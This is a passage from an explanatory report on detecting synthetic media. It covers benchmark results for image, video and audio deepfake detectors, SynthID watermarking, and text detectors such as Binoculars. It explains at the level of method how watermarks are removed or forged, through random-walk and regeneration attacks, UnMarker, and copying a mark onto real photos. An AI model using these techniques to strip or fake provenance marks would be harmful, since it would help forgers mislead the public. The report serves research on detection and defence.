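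Compression affected detection unevenly. ISPL scored 0.83 after MP3 compression, but 0.69 after Opus, a format designed partly for speech, and 0.67 after three conversions in a row between MP3 and AAC. Two neural codecs, which compress sound with an encoder and decoder network, made detection easier, with scores of 0.92 and 0.95. The organisers suggest that these decoders resemble the ones inside speech generators, so re-encoding a fake adds the kind of trace that detectors pick up. A genuine recording put through such a codec would presumably gain the same trace, but the challenge didn't test this because the organisers altered only the fakes. For the same reason, its false-alarm rates don't cover genuine recordings with added street noise or a bad phone line.

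On the raw clips, whether a generator was closed or open made little difference. ISPL's balanced accuracy averaged 0.86 on the four closed generators and 0.88 on the nine open ones. Teams improved more by submitting repeatedly and reading their scores. ISPL's score rose from 0.52 on its first submission to 0.87 on its last, and no team's first attempt reached 0.65. Nobody gets this feedback on a private generator.

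### Damage that entrants had not practised on

*Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (Hopf, Timofte and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest with 337 participants to detect fakes among damaged pictures of faces. The fakes were face swaps and reenactments, in which software transfers one person's expressions to another's face. Entrants received 1,000 training images with common kinds of damage, such as noise, compression and blur, and could add public datasets. The organisers left uncommon kinds of damage out of the training images to test whether training on the common kinds would carry over.

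The public test added a third method of making fakes, along with unfamiliar damage including black-and-white filters and semi-transparent overlays. A hidden test added another method and two more kinds of damage. The seven teams scored on both had a mean AUC of 0.88 on the public test and 0.84 on the hidden one. The winner, Shallow Real, fell only from 0.922 to 0.917, while the seventh team fell from 0.842 to 0.762. In the other NTIRE contest, on fully synthetic images, a very similar Shallow Real detector finished last of the nine leading teams on processed images, so robustness to damage in one setting did not guarantee it in another.

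Several of the strongest teams trained their detectors on a wider range of damage than the organisers supplied. HCMUS-Aqua, in fourth place, used 18 operations, including repeated JPEG compression and simulated losses in video transmission. But the contest had no test on undamaged material, so its scores do not show how much the damage reduced accuracy.

### Images passed around social media

Laboratory edits change pictures in more controlled ways than online sharing does. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) put 10,000 real and 10,000 synthetic pictures through two to six rounds of sharing on eight platforms, including WhatsApp, Facebook and Telegram. They made a second set of copies by printing pictures and scanning or photographing the prints, and by photographing screens and projections. Many of the pictures show wars, disasters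 or political events.

They tested 17 detectors and ten general-purpose AI models that can read images. The table gives the percentage of fakes caught by six of them.

| Detector | Original | Shared online | Printed or re-photographed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRCT | 93.5 | 92.8 | 64.3 |
| AIDE | 79.0 | 74.7 | 76.0 |
| DIRE | 89.7 | 90.3 | 1.4 |
| SAFE | 98.3 | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| Ojha | 64.8 | 44.6 | 36.2 |
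| GPT-4o | 96.3 | 79.4 | 69.2 |

SAFE caught the largest share of the original fakes but almost none after sharing. DIRE, which measures how closely a diffusion model can reconstruct a picture, was unaffected by sharing but missed almost every fake re-photographed from paper or a screen. Most detectors called these re-photographed fakes real, the opposite error to the false alarms in the SAFE video challenge. GPT-4o made both errors, calling re-photographed fakes real and flagging 23% of re-photographed real pictures as fake, up from 7% before re-photographing.

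The researchers fine-tuned the detectors on part of their own collection, so the generators were not entirely new to the detectors. This fine-tuning makes the benchmark a fairly clean measure of how processing affects detection, and may explain why AIDE did well here but caught only 1.5% of compressed fakes in the tests by Li, Yan and colleagues. A newer detector, *SPECTRA-Net* (2026), caught 76.7% of the original fakes in the same collection and 45.4% of the re-photographed ones.

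People also had trouble with processed pictures, but they learned quickly. Participants who judged everyday scenes recognised 47% of shared fakes before seeing two labelled examples of each kind, and 66% afterwards. The researchers then tried something similar with GPT-4o, instructing it to ignore the marks left by sharing and re-photographing. Its accuracy on re-photographed pictures rose from 73.1% to 78.6%.

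### Commercial detectors and an unreleased generator

Succinct Labs' *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* comes closest to testing detectors on a privately built generator. The company collected 1,563 authentic images, including receipts, news pictures and photos of front doors, cars and products. It had five generators edit some of them, for example by adding damage to a car or a delivery bag to a doorstep, and imitate the others from a text description. Four of the generators were closed, including a then-unreleased beta of xAI's Grok Imagine. The company then sent all the images, authentic and generated, to seven commercial detectors.

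On unaltered images, TruthScan caught 95% of the fakes, AI or Not 94% and Resemble 81%. The other four detectors caught between 36% and 49%. The top three also did well on Grok. Succinct Labs reports initial rates of 98% for TruthScan and 90% for both Resemble and AI or Not, which seem to refer to the Grok images because they differ from the averages over all five generators. The public could not use the Grok product, so detection companies can't have trained on it unless they had early access. But they could have trained on earlier Grok models, which a forger's private generator might not resemble.

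The seven detectors' average detection rate was 55% for Grok and 54% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image, a model already on sale. It was highest, at 78%, for Qwen-Image, the only open generator. This fits the idea that open generators are easier to catch, but one open model is not enough to establish it.

Succinct Labs next applied a mix of ordinary edits, such as cropping, blur and compression, to the Grok and Gemini images at two strengths. Detection rates for the three leading detectors fell from 98% to 36%, from 90% to 11% and from 90% to 13%. Even the milder edits made nearly every detector impractical on the Grok images. TruthScan was still usable on the Gemini images after the stronger edits.

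The company did not apply the edits to the authentic photographs, so we don't know how many edited authentic photographs the detectors would have flagged as fake. The company develops cryptographic software and concludes that people should prove which images are real instead of detecting fakes, so it has an interest in detectors doing badly. However, it registered its main hypothesis in advance and published the images and code.

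The results also conflict with the 100-image comparison by Deshmukh and colleagues, in which TruthScan caught about a third of the fakes and Reality Defender more than four-fifths. Here Reality Defender caught 38%. The small images and face swaps in that comparison may explain some of the difference. A buyer should test a commercial detector on the kind of file it will receive.

### Do the two losses add up?

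A fake from a privately built generator will usually be unfamiliar to the detector and will also have been compressed, edited or re-recorded. Suppose a detector catches 95% of untouched fakes from generators it was trained on, 75% of untouched fakes from other generators, and 80% of compressed fakes from the generators it was trained on. If the two losses of 20 and 15 points add, it should catch 60% of compressed fakes from unfamiliar generators. If compression lowers detection more for unfamiliar fakes than for familiar ones, it will catch fewer.

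Most studies can't distinguish these cases. *SciFigDetect* (2026), a benchmark of synthetic scientific figures, measures the effects of an unfamiliar generator and of compression separately. Detectors trained on figures from one closed generator did much worse on figures from another, and a CLIP-based detector fell from 71.9% to 55.7% accuracy after very light JPEG compression. But the compression test used detectors trained on both generators, so it doesn't show how compression affects detection of an unfamiliar one. Hopf and colleagues added new fakes and new damage at the same time, so their results don't separate the two effects. The two NTIRE image tracks and the SAFE video tasks separate clean files from processed ones, but their published results don't break down the processed files by generator.

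In *TrueFake*, Dell'Anna and colleagues trained six detectors on fakes from StyleGAN2 and SDXL, then tested them on those two generators and six others, before and after the images were shared on social media. The table below shows the percentage of fakes caught, averaged from their results. The last column shows the percentage of real photographs flagged as fake after being shared on Facebook.

| Detector | Familiar, original | Familiar, Facebook | Unseen, original | Unseen, Facebook | Real flagged |
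|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-D | 97 | 89 | 92 | 87 | 11 |
| P2G | 97 | 50 | 89 | 55 | 0 |
| R50-E2P | 99 | 81 | 80 | 70 | 18 |
| R50-ND | 100 | 93 | 72 | 77 | 8 |
| MISLNet | 100 | 85 | 48 | 74 | 58 |
| NPR | 100 | 11 | 47 | 4 | 0 |

Facebook's processing lowered all six detectors' detection rates by fewer percentage points on unseen generators than on familiar ones. P2G lost 47 points on familiar fakes. The same loss on unseen fakes would have left it catching 42% of them, but it caught 55%. This is partly because Facebook can't make a detector miss fakes it was already missing, and NPR caught only 47% of unseen fakes to begin with. MISLNet's apparent improvement is worthless because it also flagged more than half of the real photographs as fake.

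This is decent evidence against compounding, but only for a narrow case. All eight generators are open, and most of the six unseen ones are relatives of the two in training, such as StyleGAN3 and several versions of Stable Diffusion. The pattern may differ for less familiar generators. In the commercial test, TruthScan caught nearly all the untouched Grok images, but simple edits lowered its detection rate far more on Grok than on Gemini. If a detector picks up a new generator's traces only weakly, its score on a clean file may be barely above the threshold, and a small amount of damage can then drop it below. Alternatively, Grok's images might be more fragile for reasons unrelated to novelty.

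Defenders who can't get samples from the generator can still prepare for a platform's processing by uploading their own files, downloading them and training detectors on the results. *Bridging the Gap* (2025) uses a fixed set of shared videos to imitate a social network's compression, so researchers don't have to upload a whole training collection. But platforms change their settings, and a forger who processes files to evade detection can choose whichever method the available detectors handle worst.

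Trapeznikov and colleagues already have data for a better test of compounding. Their 78 processed fakes came evenly from 13 generators, six that had supplied feedback to the teams and seven that were withheld. Scoring each change separately for the two groups would show whether compression and noise reduce detection more for the withheld generators, four of which are closed models.

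## Can watermarks catch what detectors miss?

Generators leave traces by accident, and a new decoder or heavy compression can remove them. A generator's operator adds a watermark on purpose, designs it to survive ordinary processing, and holds the secret key needed to find it. If the operator of a new generator watermarks its output, nobody has to guess what that output looks like to detect it.

### How SynthID marks a picture

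Google DeepMind's SynthID is the best-documented watermark in wide use. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel et al., 2025) describes the version for pictures. SynthID marks the finished picture, so Google can use one system for all its generators, including future ones. Some other schemes build the mark into the generator. Tree-Ring, for example, hides a pattern in the random noise a diffusion model starts from.

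Two neural networks do the work. The encoder makes a copy of the picture with small changes to its pixels, and the decoder scores any picture for how likely it is to carry the mark. Google trains them to minimise

E[ ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1) ], subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

Here x is a picture, f the encoder, g the decoder and τ a random edit such as a crop, a rotation or JPEG compression. E is the average over many pictures and edits. The loss ℓ is large when the decoder is wrong, so the first term penalises missed marks and the second penalises false alarms. The distance d measures how different the marked copy looks, and ε is its upper limit. A higher limit would allow a stronger mark that survives more editing, but viewers might notice it. During development, Google's team compared marked and unmarked versions side by side, with the aim that they could do little better than guess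 which was which.

The watermark also carries a short message, the payload. SynthID-O, the variant Google offers to partner companies, fits 136 bits into a 512 × 512 pixel image, enough to record which company or model made it. The decoder's code is not public, but Google can offer partner companies both the encoder and the decoder as a service. OpenAI runs a public checker for SynthID marks on its own output.

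To turn the decoder's score into a verdict, Google's engineers first score a large collection of pictures that they know carry no watermark. They then calculate a p-value for each new picture:

p = (1 + number of unmarked pictures that score at least as high) / (1 + number of unmarked pictures)

Suppose the collection has 9,999 pictures and four of them score at least as high as the new one. Then the new picture's p-value is 5 / 10,000, or 0.05%. If the engineers flag everything with a p-value of 0.1% or less, they will falsely flag at most one unmarked picture in a thousand on average, as long as the unmarked pictures resemble those in the collection.

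Many other schemes count matching bits instead. *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a 32-bit message, where a detector must read at least 23 bits correctly to count the picture as watermarked. If the bits read from an unmarked picture were fair coin flips, 23 or more would match about 1% of the time. Gowal and colleagues avoid this assumption because the bits usually aren't fair coin flips, so the true false-alarm rate can differ from the calculated one.

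In its own tests, Google ran SynthID-O, the partner variant of its watermark, on 10,000 photographs with the false-alarm rate set to 0.1%. Across 30 kinds of everyday edit at random strengths, it detected 99.98% of the marks. With each edit at its most severe, it detected 99.72%, compared with 83.37% for the best competing system.

Even so, the watermark results are far better than those of any trace detector. On the imaginary platform with a million files, 1% of them fake, the best detector from the SAFE video challenge was right on one of every 15 flags. If every fake carried a SynthID-O mark, the watermark test would flag 9,972 fakes and 990 real files, so 91% of its flags would be right. If only one fake in ten carried a mark, the test would still flag 990 real files but only about 1,000 fakes, so half of its flags would be wrong and it would miss nine fakes in ten. The share of fakes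 that carry a mark therefore matters more than another fraction of a percent of accuracy.

### Marking text through word choice

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word, or part of a word, from a list of candidates with different probabilities. The Columbia Journalism Review explains that SynthID's text version adjusts some of these probabilities in a way that software can detect.

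A simple scheme by Kirchenbauer and colleagues shows how this can work. At each step, the generator uses the key and the preceding text to put part of its vocabulary on a "green" list, and it makes the green words somewhat more likely. Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green words. Suppose half the vocabulary is green each time. An unmarked text of n words will then contain about n/2 green words, and the test statistic is

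z = (G − n/2) / √(n/4)

where G is the number of green words. A text of 200 words with 130 green ones has z = 30 / 7.07, or about 4.2. Unmarked text would reach that by chance less than once in 50,000 times.

A watermark's signal builds up word by word, so short texts are harder to check. According to i-SCOOP's summary of Google's documentation, detection confidence can fall after heavy rewriting or translation, and the watermark is less effective on factual answers because the model has less freedom to vary them.

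### Who marks their output now

In early October 2026, Google opened SynthID.com, where anyone can check an image, video or audio clip for a SynthID watermark. The site recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao. Apple will join soon, according to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*. PPC Land also lists the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs among the adopters announced in May 2026, but SynthID.com does not. PPC Land reports that more than 100 billion images and videos had been marked by May.

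Google's SynthID Detector site displays the notice "This is not a general AI detector" (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*). The site can find no watermark in a fake if the generator's maker doesn't use SynthID, if the file was made before the maker adopted it, or if heavy editing has weakened the signal. Novak (2026, *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*) uploaded an image from xAI's Grok, and the result said that no watermark was found and that a non-partner might have made the image. He worries that many people will take such a result to mean a picture is real.

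A clean result's value as evidence depends on how the faker chose the tool. If four out of five fakes on the imaginary platform carried watermarks, a clean result would cut the chance that a file is fake from 1% to about 0.2%. But someone planning a political forgery can choose a tool that adds no watermark, and then a clean result is no evidence that the file is real.

Other companies run separate systems. Meta's checker failed to recognise some of Meta's own images after cropping. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping can destroy the signal, according to EBU Spotlight, a verification site from the European Broadcasting Union. TikTok also has a preview checker. A fact-checker may therefore have to visit several sites to check one suspicious picture. SynthID.com bans automated bulk checks, but OpenAI lets developers build checks for its own output into their software.

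OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains why the company adopted SynthID watermarks for images in May 2026 and for audio in July. It already attached signed records of a file's origin in the C2PA format, but taking a screenshot or changing the file type can remove them. If OpenAI's checking tool finds neither a record nor a watermark, the result is inconclusive about whether OpenAI's tools made the image.

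### What the law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable way, as far as technically feasible. The Act, as adopted in 2024, applies this duty from August 2026, although the European Commission later proposed extra time for systems already on the market. OpenAI announced on 5 October 2026 that it was extending its marking to text in the EU to comply. The duty covers open-source systems and those a company builds for its own use, but not systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

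California's AI Transparency Act, in operation since August 2026, is narrower. It applies to companies whose publicly accessible generators have more than a million monthly users, and covers images, video and audio but not text. Ahmed (2026) says in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that these companies must provide data on the origin of the images they generate and offer the public free detection tools. Ahmed's colleagues at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots after the law took effect and found that the chatbots still failed to spot AI-generated images. This doesn't show that the companies broke the law, since they may offer the required tool outside the chatbot.

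A forger's private generator has no public users, so California's law does not cover it. The EU's law may formally apply, but regulators would have to find the generator before they could enforce it.

### Can an attacker always remove a watermark?

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, distinguish weak watermarks from strong ones. A weak watermark survives a specified set of changes, such as crops or replaced words. A strong one survives anything that an attacker with limited computing power can do, unless the attacker makes the output noticeably worse. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions:

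1. The attacker can judge quality, meaning whether an altered output is as good a response to the prompt as the original.
2. The attacker can make small random changes that preserve quality at least some of the time, and enough such changes can lead from one good output to any other.

In the proof, the attacker takes a random walk from a marked output, making a small change, keeping it if the quality has not dropped, and repeating. Marked outputs have to be a small fraction of all good outputs, because otherwise the watermark test would often flag human work. After enough steps, the output no longer depends on the starting point or the key, so the test flags it only about as often as it flags unmarked material. The attacker doesn't need to know the key or which scheme the operator used.

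The first assumption is plausible because judging an essay is usually easier than writing one. The second fails for some prompts, such as a request to solve a set of equations. Zhang and colleagues argue that an operator can't watermark the output there either, since the operator and the attacker both need many good outputs to choose from. They also expect attackers to gain ground as models improve, because better models can judge outputs more reliably and follow more exacting instructions, which leave less room for a watermark.

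The theorem is limited because its walk preserves quality but not content. This doesn't matter to a student who wants any good essay, but a forger who needs to show a particular politician in a particular room has to count those details as part of the quality. Fewer changes are then acceptable, so the walk may take much longer. The theorem does not rule out watermarks that make removal slow or expensive.

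Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on three text watermarks with Meta's language model Llama 2. It cut the average z-scores from 6.2 to 1.6, 8.2 to 1.5 and 3.5 to 0.7. All three final scores were below 1.645, the usual cut-off for a 5% false-alarm rate. The researchers then had OpenAI's GPT-4 compare the altered texts with the originals on a scale from −1 to +1, where 0 means no preference. The averages were between −0.07 and −0.09, so quality fell only slightly.

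Zhao and colleagues prove a more specific result for pictures. Their attack adds random noise to a marked picture, or to a compressed representation of it, and then has a generative model reconstruct a clean one. Suppose a watermark changes a picture by at most Δ, the noise has strength σ, and L measures how much of the change survives in the representation. Then no test with a false-alarm rate of α can detect the mark more often than

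Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + LΔ/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the noise is as strong as the surviving change (LΔ/σ = 1), a test with a 1% false-alarm rate can find at most about 9% of the marks. If the change is three times as strong as the noise, the limit is 75%. The reconstruction can't bring the mark back, because the model works only from the noisy version.

The bound applies to any watermark of this type, including those not yet invented. But removing a watermark with a larger Δ takes more noise, which also destroys more of the picture. Tree-Ring has a large Δ because it alters a picture's composition rather than making small pixel changes, and it resisted the attack in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. RivaGAN, which makes small pixel changes, lost 98% of its marks.

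### What happened in practice

Tree-Ring watermarks can be removed. The scheme was one of two in a track of "Erasing the Invisible", a competition at the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference in which teams had to remove watermarks from pictures without spoiling them. Ding, An and colleagues count 2,722 submissions from 298 teams in *A Technical Report on “Erasing the Invisible”*. In one track, entrants knew which watermarking methods the organisers had used but not the settings, and in the other they knew neither. The top five teams removed the watermarks from at least 89% of the pictures on average while preserving high visual quality.

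*First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning entry. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the organisers' tests still detected the watermark in 3.7% of its images in the first track and 4.3% in the second, so knowing the watermarking method gave the winners little advantage. Entrants could check their results on a leaderboard up to five times a day. Public checkers such as SynthID.com now give attackers similar feedback, which is a good reason for Google to limit how many files each person can check.

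In 2025, researchers at the University of Waterloo in Canada published UnMarker, a program for removing watermarks that needs no information about them. The university's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes* explains that an invisible mark has to lie in the picture's frequency spectrum to survive editing, so a program can look for unusual frequencies and disturb them. The university reports that this worked more than half the time, including against SynthID and Meta's Stable Signature.

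According to United Nations University's *UnMarker the AI tool that exposes the fatal flaw in deepfake defense*, UnMarker cut detection of the most resistant watermark to 43% and detection of SynthID from 100% to about 21%. The article wrongly calls anything below 50% no better than chance. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, guessing would find only 1% of the marks, so a platform that still found 21% would catch many careless users, though it would be much less useful against a forger who needs only one picture to get through. *DeMark*, a 2026 paper that proposes a rival method, objects that UnMarker causes noticeable quality loss and can take five minutes per picture. That matters to someone removing watermarks in bulk, but hardly to someone with one forgery.

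General-purpose image editors can also remove some watermarks. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open generator FLUX with the watermark-removal tool UnMarker on images from 100 prompts. When the attacks included a 10% crop, 56% of the Tree-Ring watermarks remained detectable after GPT-4o and 18% after UnMarker. OpenAI's service now adds a SynthID watermark to its images, so a forger who used it would probably replace one watermark with another. A forger who runs FLUX on their own computer avoids this.

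Some newer schemes do no better. In *Diffusion-Based Image Editing for Breaking Robust Watermarks* (2025), several schemes designed to be robust had detection rates near 100% on untouched pictures, but one of them, VINE, fell to 0% after regeneration. The paper counts a mark as found only if the decoder reads the entire message correctly, so a test that tolerates some errors, like the 23-of-32 rule, would probably find more.

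*MarkNull* (2026) reports that SynthID withstood a weaker attack and failed badly against more advanced ones. The percentages are rough because the test used only 20 pictures from Google's Imagen 3 and relied on the chatbot Gemini to check for the mark, but the result broadly agrees with UnMarker's. Gowal and colleagues acknowledge that perfect security is impossible and say they aim to make attacks difficult and expensive at scale.

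### Removal leaves traces too

A forger who removes a watermark wants the picture to pass as ordinary. Goonatilake and Ateniese (2026), in *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough*, tested whether pictures altered by six removal methods, including UnMarker and a version of the random walk, could do so. For each method, they trained a detector to tell its output from clean pictures. With a false-alarm target of 1%, every detector caught at least 99% of its method's output. Of 750 pictures they checked from five of the methods, only one had lost its watermark, stayed close to the original and escaped the detector.

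Goonatilake and Ateniese also adjusted the output of one removal method until 99.97% of it escaped the existing detector, but a newly trained detector separated the adjusted pictures from clean ones perfectly. These results are encouraging for defenders who can get labelled output from the removal program. The researchers say their experiments don't establish whether a detector would recognise a method it has never seen, so a forger with a private removal program would have much the same advantage as one with a private generator. They also prove that, under idealised conditions, a program could remove the mark without leaving any trace, so defenders can't count on removal always being detectable.

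Watermarks can leave traces that people without the key can find. In *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (2026), a small classifier identified which scheme had marked a picture, using only the picture. An attacker can use this to choose a removal method, and a platform could use the same approach to spot marked pictures without waiting for an operator to share its decoder.

### Forged watermarks

An attacker can also add a watermark to a genuine photograph so that a checker labels it as AI-generated. A politician caught on camera could use this to discredit the picture. *Evaluation of Security of ML-based Watermarking* (2024) shows that an attacker can copy the message from a watermarked picture into any unmarked one, with fewer than 1% of its bits wrong and hardly any visible change.

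Gowal and colleagues describe two defences against forged SynthID marks. They train the encoder to make each mark depend on the picture's content, so that a mark copied from one picture is unlikely to work on another. They also suggest keeping a database of numerical fingerprints of generated pictures and accepting a mark as genuine only if the picture matches one. This would catch a forged mark on a photograph that never passed through Google's systems, but storing and searching fingerprints for billions of pictures is expensive, and false matches increase as the database grows.

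In 2026, a developer with the username Aloshdenny published code and said it could strip SynthID marks and insert them into ordinary photographs. AI Productivity's *Google Disputes Claim That Its SynthID AI Watermark Was Reverse-Engineered* reports that Google denies this.

A genuine watermark does not prove that AI generated the whole file, because SynthID.com detects watermarks in files that a partner's model edited as well as in files it generated. A real photograph retouched with such a tool may therefore test positive for a watermark even though the event it shows took place.

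### Generators without a watermark

The builder of a private generator doesn't have to remove or forge a watermark, because they can simply not add one. Better encoders, stricter tests and wider partnerships don't change this. Watermarks can identify much of the synthetic material made with popular commercial tools, leaving investigators fewer files to examine, but the output of privately built generators will be among the files that remain.

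Open weights create a second gap. A company that runs a closed generator can mark every picture before the customer receives it, but someone who downloads a generator can leave out a separate marking step such as SynthID's. Google's *SynthID Detector* describes a partnership to mark videos that people make with Nvidia's Cosmos through a preview service on Nvidia's website. Nvidia also releases Cosmos models for download, and people who run their own copies decide whether to mark the videos.

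Developers can instead build the mark into the weights. Stable Signature fine-tunes the decoder of a latent diffusion model so that every picture it produces carries the mark. Users have no separate watermarking step to skip, but anyone with the weights can train the decoder further or replace it with an unmarked one. Gowal and colleagues list better security for open models as future work.

A 2025 amendment to California's law bars sites that host downloadable generators from knowingly offering any that don't add the required disclosures, starting in January 2027. This could make unmarked generators harder to find, but it won't remove copies that people already have. Developers also still have to choose between keeping weights closed to protect a watermark and releasing them so that researchers can study the generator's traces. For an unmarked file from either kind of generator, investigators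 still have to rely on trace detectors and ordinary evidence about where the file came from.

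## Do text detectors recognise language models they have not seen?

Text gives a detector less evidence than a picture does. It has no pixels in which a decoder can leave traces, and anyone can retype it. Unless the text is watermarked, a detector has to rely on the words and sentence patterns that language models use more often than people do.

### Two ways to score a text

Trained classifiers work like the image detectors described earlier. Their makers collect text that people wrote before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, have language models write a counterpart to each piece, and train the classifier on both. Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) report in *Hitting a Moving Target* that the commercial detector Pangram was trained this way on millions of texts. Its makers also kept adding texts close to the network's decision boundary to the training data.

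Zero-shot methods need no examples of the generator's text. They use a reference language model, which assigns a probability to each possible next word, to measure how predictable the text's actual words were. The surprise of a word is minus the natural logarithm of its probability, so a word with a probability of 0.5 has a surprise of 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a surprise of 4.6. Language models mostly pick likely words, so their text usually has a lower average surprise than human writing.

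This breaks down when an unusual prompt produced the text. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, give the example of GPT-4 writing a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. Without the prompt, words such as "capybara" and "black holes" look very unlikely together, so a simple predictability test would call the passage human. Their method, Binoculars, corrects for this with a ratio:

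B = P / X

P is the average surprise of Falcon-7B-Instruct, an open chat model, at the words in the text. X is the average surprise it would have if Falcon-7B, the same model before its training as an assistant, had chosen the next word at every position. An odd subject raises both numbers, so the ratio changes much less. For the capybara passage:

1. P was 2.20, well above the average for both human and machine text.
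2. B was 0.73, so X must have been about 3.0.
3. Binoculars labels a text synthetic if B is below 0.901. With the same X, the passage would have needed a P above 2.7 to pass as human.

The detector Binoculars caught more than 90% of ChatGPT's text at a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, although its developers used no ChatGPT text to build it. They suspect that it works on unfamiliar models because most language models have nearly identical components and are trained largely on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Models trained on the same pages tend to give high probabilities to the same words.

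The method also flags famous human writing that models have memorised. The US Constitution scored 0.76, and three of the 11 famous texts that Hans and colleagues tried were classified as machine-written. Short passages are harder to classify because there are fewer words to average. Binoculars often labels machine text as human in languages that Falcon handles poorly. Unusual prompts had little effect on detection. When the researchers asked the open model Llama 2 to write like a pirate, the detection rate fell by only 1%.

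Binoculars has done much worse on newer models. *SnapJudge* (Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra, 2026) tested it at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. It caught 77% of chat-model texts from RAID, a large 2024 benchmark, but 24% of the synthetic texts in MIRAGE, a 2025 benchmark. It caught less than 1% of passages that five frontier models wrote for mathematical papers. The researchers' own classifier, trained only on scientific papers, caught 82% on RAID and 99.7% on MIRAGE, so a trained detector can transfer to unfamiliar kinds of writing too.

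### Four detectors on the same passages

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) compared three commercial detectors with a free one, RoBERTa, which was trained on output from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They collected 1,992 passages that people wrote before 2020, including news, blogs, novels and reviews, and had each of four language models write a matching set. The table shows error rates in percent when each detector flags passages that score above 0.5.

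| Detector | Human text flagged | GPT-4.1 missed | Claude Opus 4 missed | Claude Sonnet 4 missed | Gemini 2.0 Flash missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.0 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| GPTZero | 0.7 | 0.3 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| OriginalityAI | 0.1 | 16.1 | 37.3 | 18.8 | 2.7 |
| RoBERTa | 95.0 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.7 |

Pangram and GPTZero each had similar error rates on all four models. OriginalityAI's error rates varied more, mostly because of its threshold, since its AUC was at least 0.98 for every model and genre. When Jabarian and Imas used the test passages to choose a separate threshold for each genre, OriginalityAI missed at most 4.5% of any model's text in any genre. As with images, outsiders could not set thresholds this way for a private generator.

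GPTZero had more trouble with passages under 50 words. It missed 20% of Gemini's short restaurant reviews, while Pangram missed 7%. These results may overstate how well the detectors recognise short AI text, because one short passage that Jabarian and Imas print as an example is a refusal by Claude Sonnet 4 to joke about people with dwarfism, and few human reviewers or reporters write like that.

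The stable results for Pangram and GPTZero do not show that they can catch unseen models. All four models were commercially available, and the study does not report which of them the two companies had trained their detectors on.

### Models newer than the detector

Detectors still easily catch plainly prompted text from more recent models. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero caught all 200 texts from GPT-5.3, Gemini 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5. In June 2026, Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors on Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none missed more than 1% of passages written from a short prompt. But again, the detector companies could have trained on text from these models before the tests.

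Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, ruled out that possibility by training detectors in the order in which models came out. They had 23 versions of models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts that predate ChatGPT. They then trained classifiers to separate the rewrites from the originals, with thresholds that flagged 1% of human abstracts. A classifier typically caught 99.9% of rewrites by a version it had trained on. The table shows how well classifiers detected rewrites by versions that were new to them.

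| Classifier trained on | Tested on | Rewrites caught |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's earlier versions | Llama 4 | 99.2% |
| Alibaba's earlier versions | Qwen3 | 94.7% |
| OpenAI's earlier versions | GPT-5 | 26.6% |
| Meta's earlier versions | Muse-Glimmer | 3.8% |
| GPT-4o only | Llama 3.3 | 99.5% |
| Qwen2.5 only | Qwen3.8 | 86% |
| GPT-4 only | GPT-5.4 | 0.2% |

Classifiers trained on a company's earlier models caught more than 85% of rewrites by 18 of its 20 later versions, all except GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer. How well classifiers transferred to a new model did not depend much on which company made it. Classifiers trained on newer models could also miss text from older ones, and those trained on the latest OpenAI models missed nearly all of GPT-4's rewrites.

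Vocabulary explains much of the pattern. Nakajima and Mizuno measured how far apart two models' word frequencies were with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = (P + Q) / 2

P and Q are the two sets of word frequencies, M is their average, and KL measures how far one set departs from another. The resulting distance is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the models share no words. The greater the distance between two versions, the smaller the share of rewrites caught tended to be (rank correlation −0.85 over all 253 pairs). GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer were the two versions farthest from any predecessor from the same company. Defenders could use this distance as an early warning for a new public model, because it requires only a sample of the model's writing, but they have no such sample for a private model.

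Combining detectors can catch more text from unseen models, but it also raises more false alarms. One test ran 22 classifiers, one for each version older than Muse-Glimmer, and flagged any abstract that at least one of them flagged. This caught 82% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, but the full set of 23 classifiers flagged 12% of human abstracts. A single classifier trained on all 23 versions kept false alarms below 1% but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, even though its training data included some of them.

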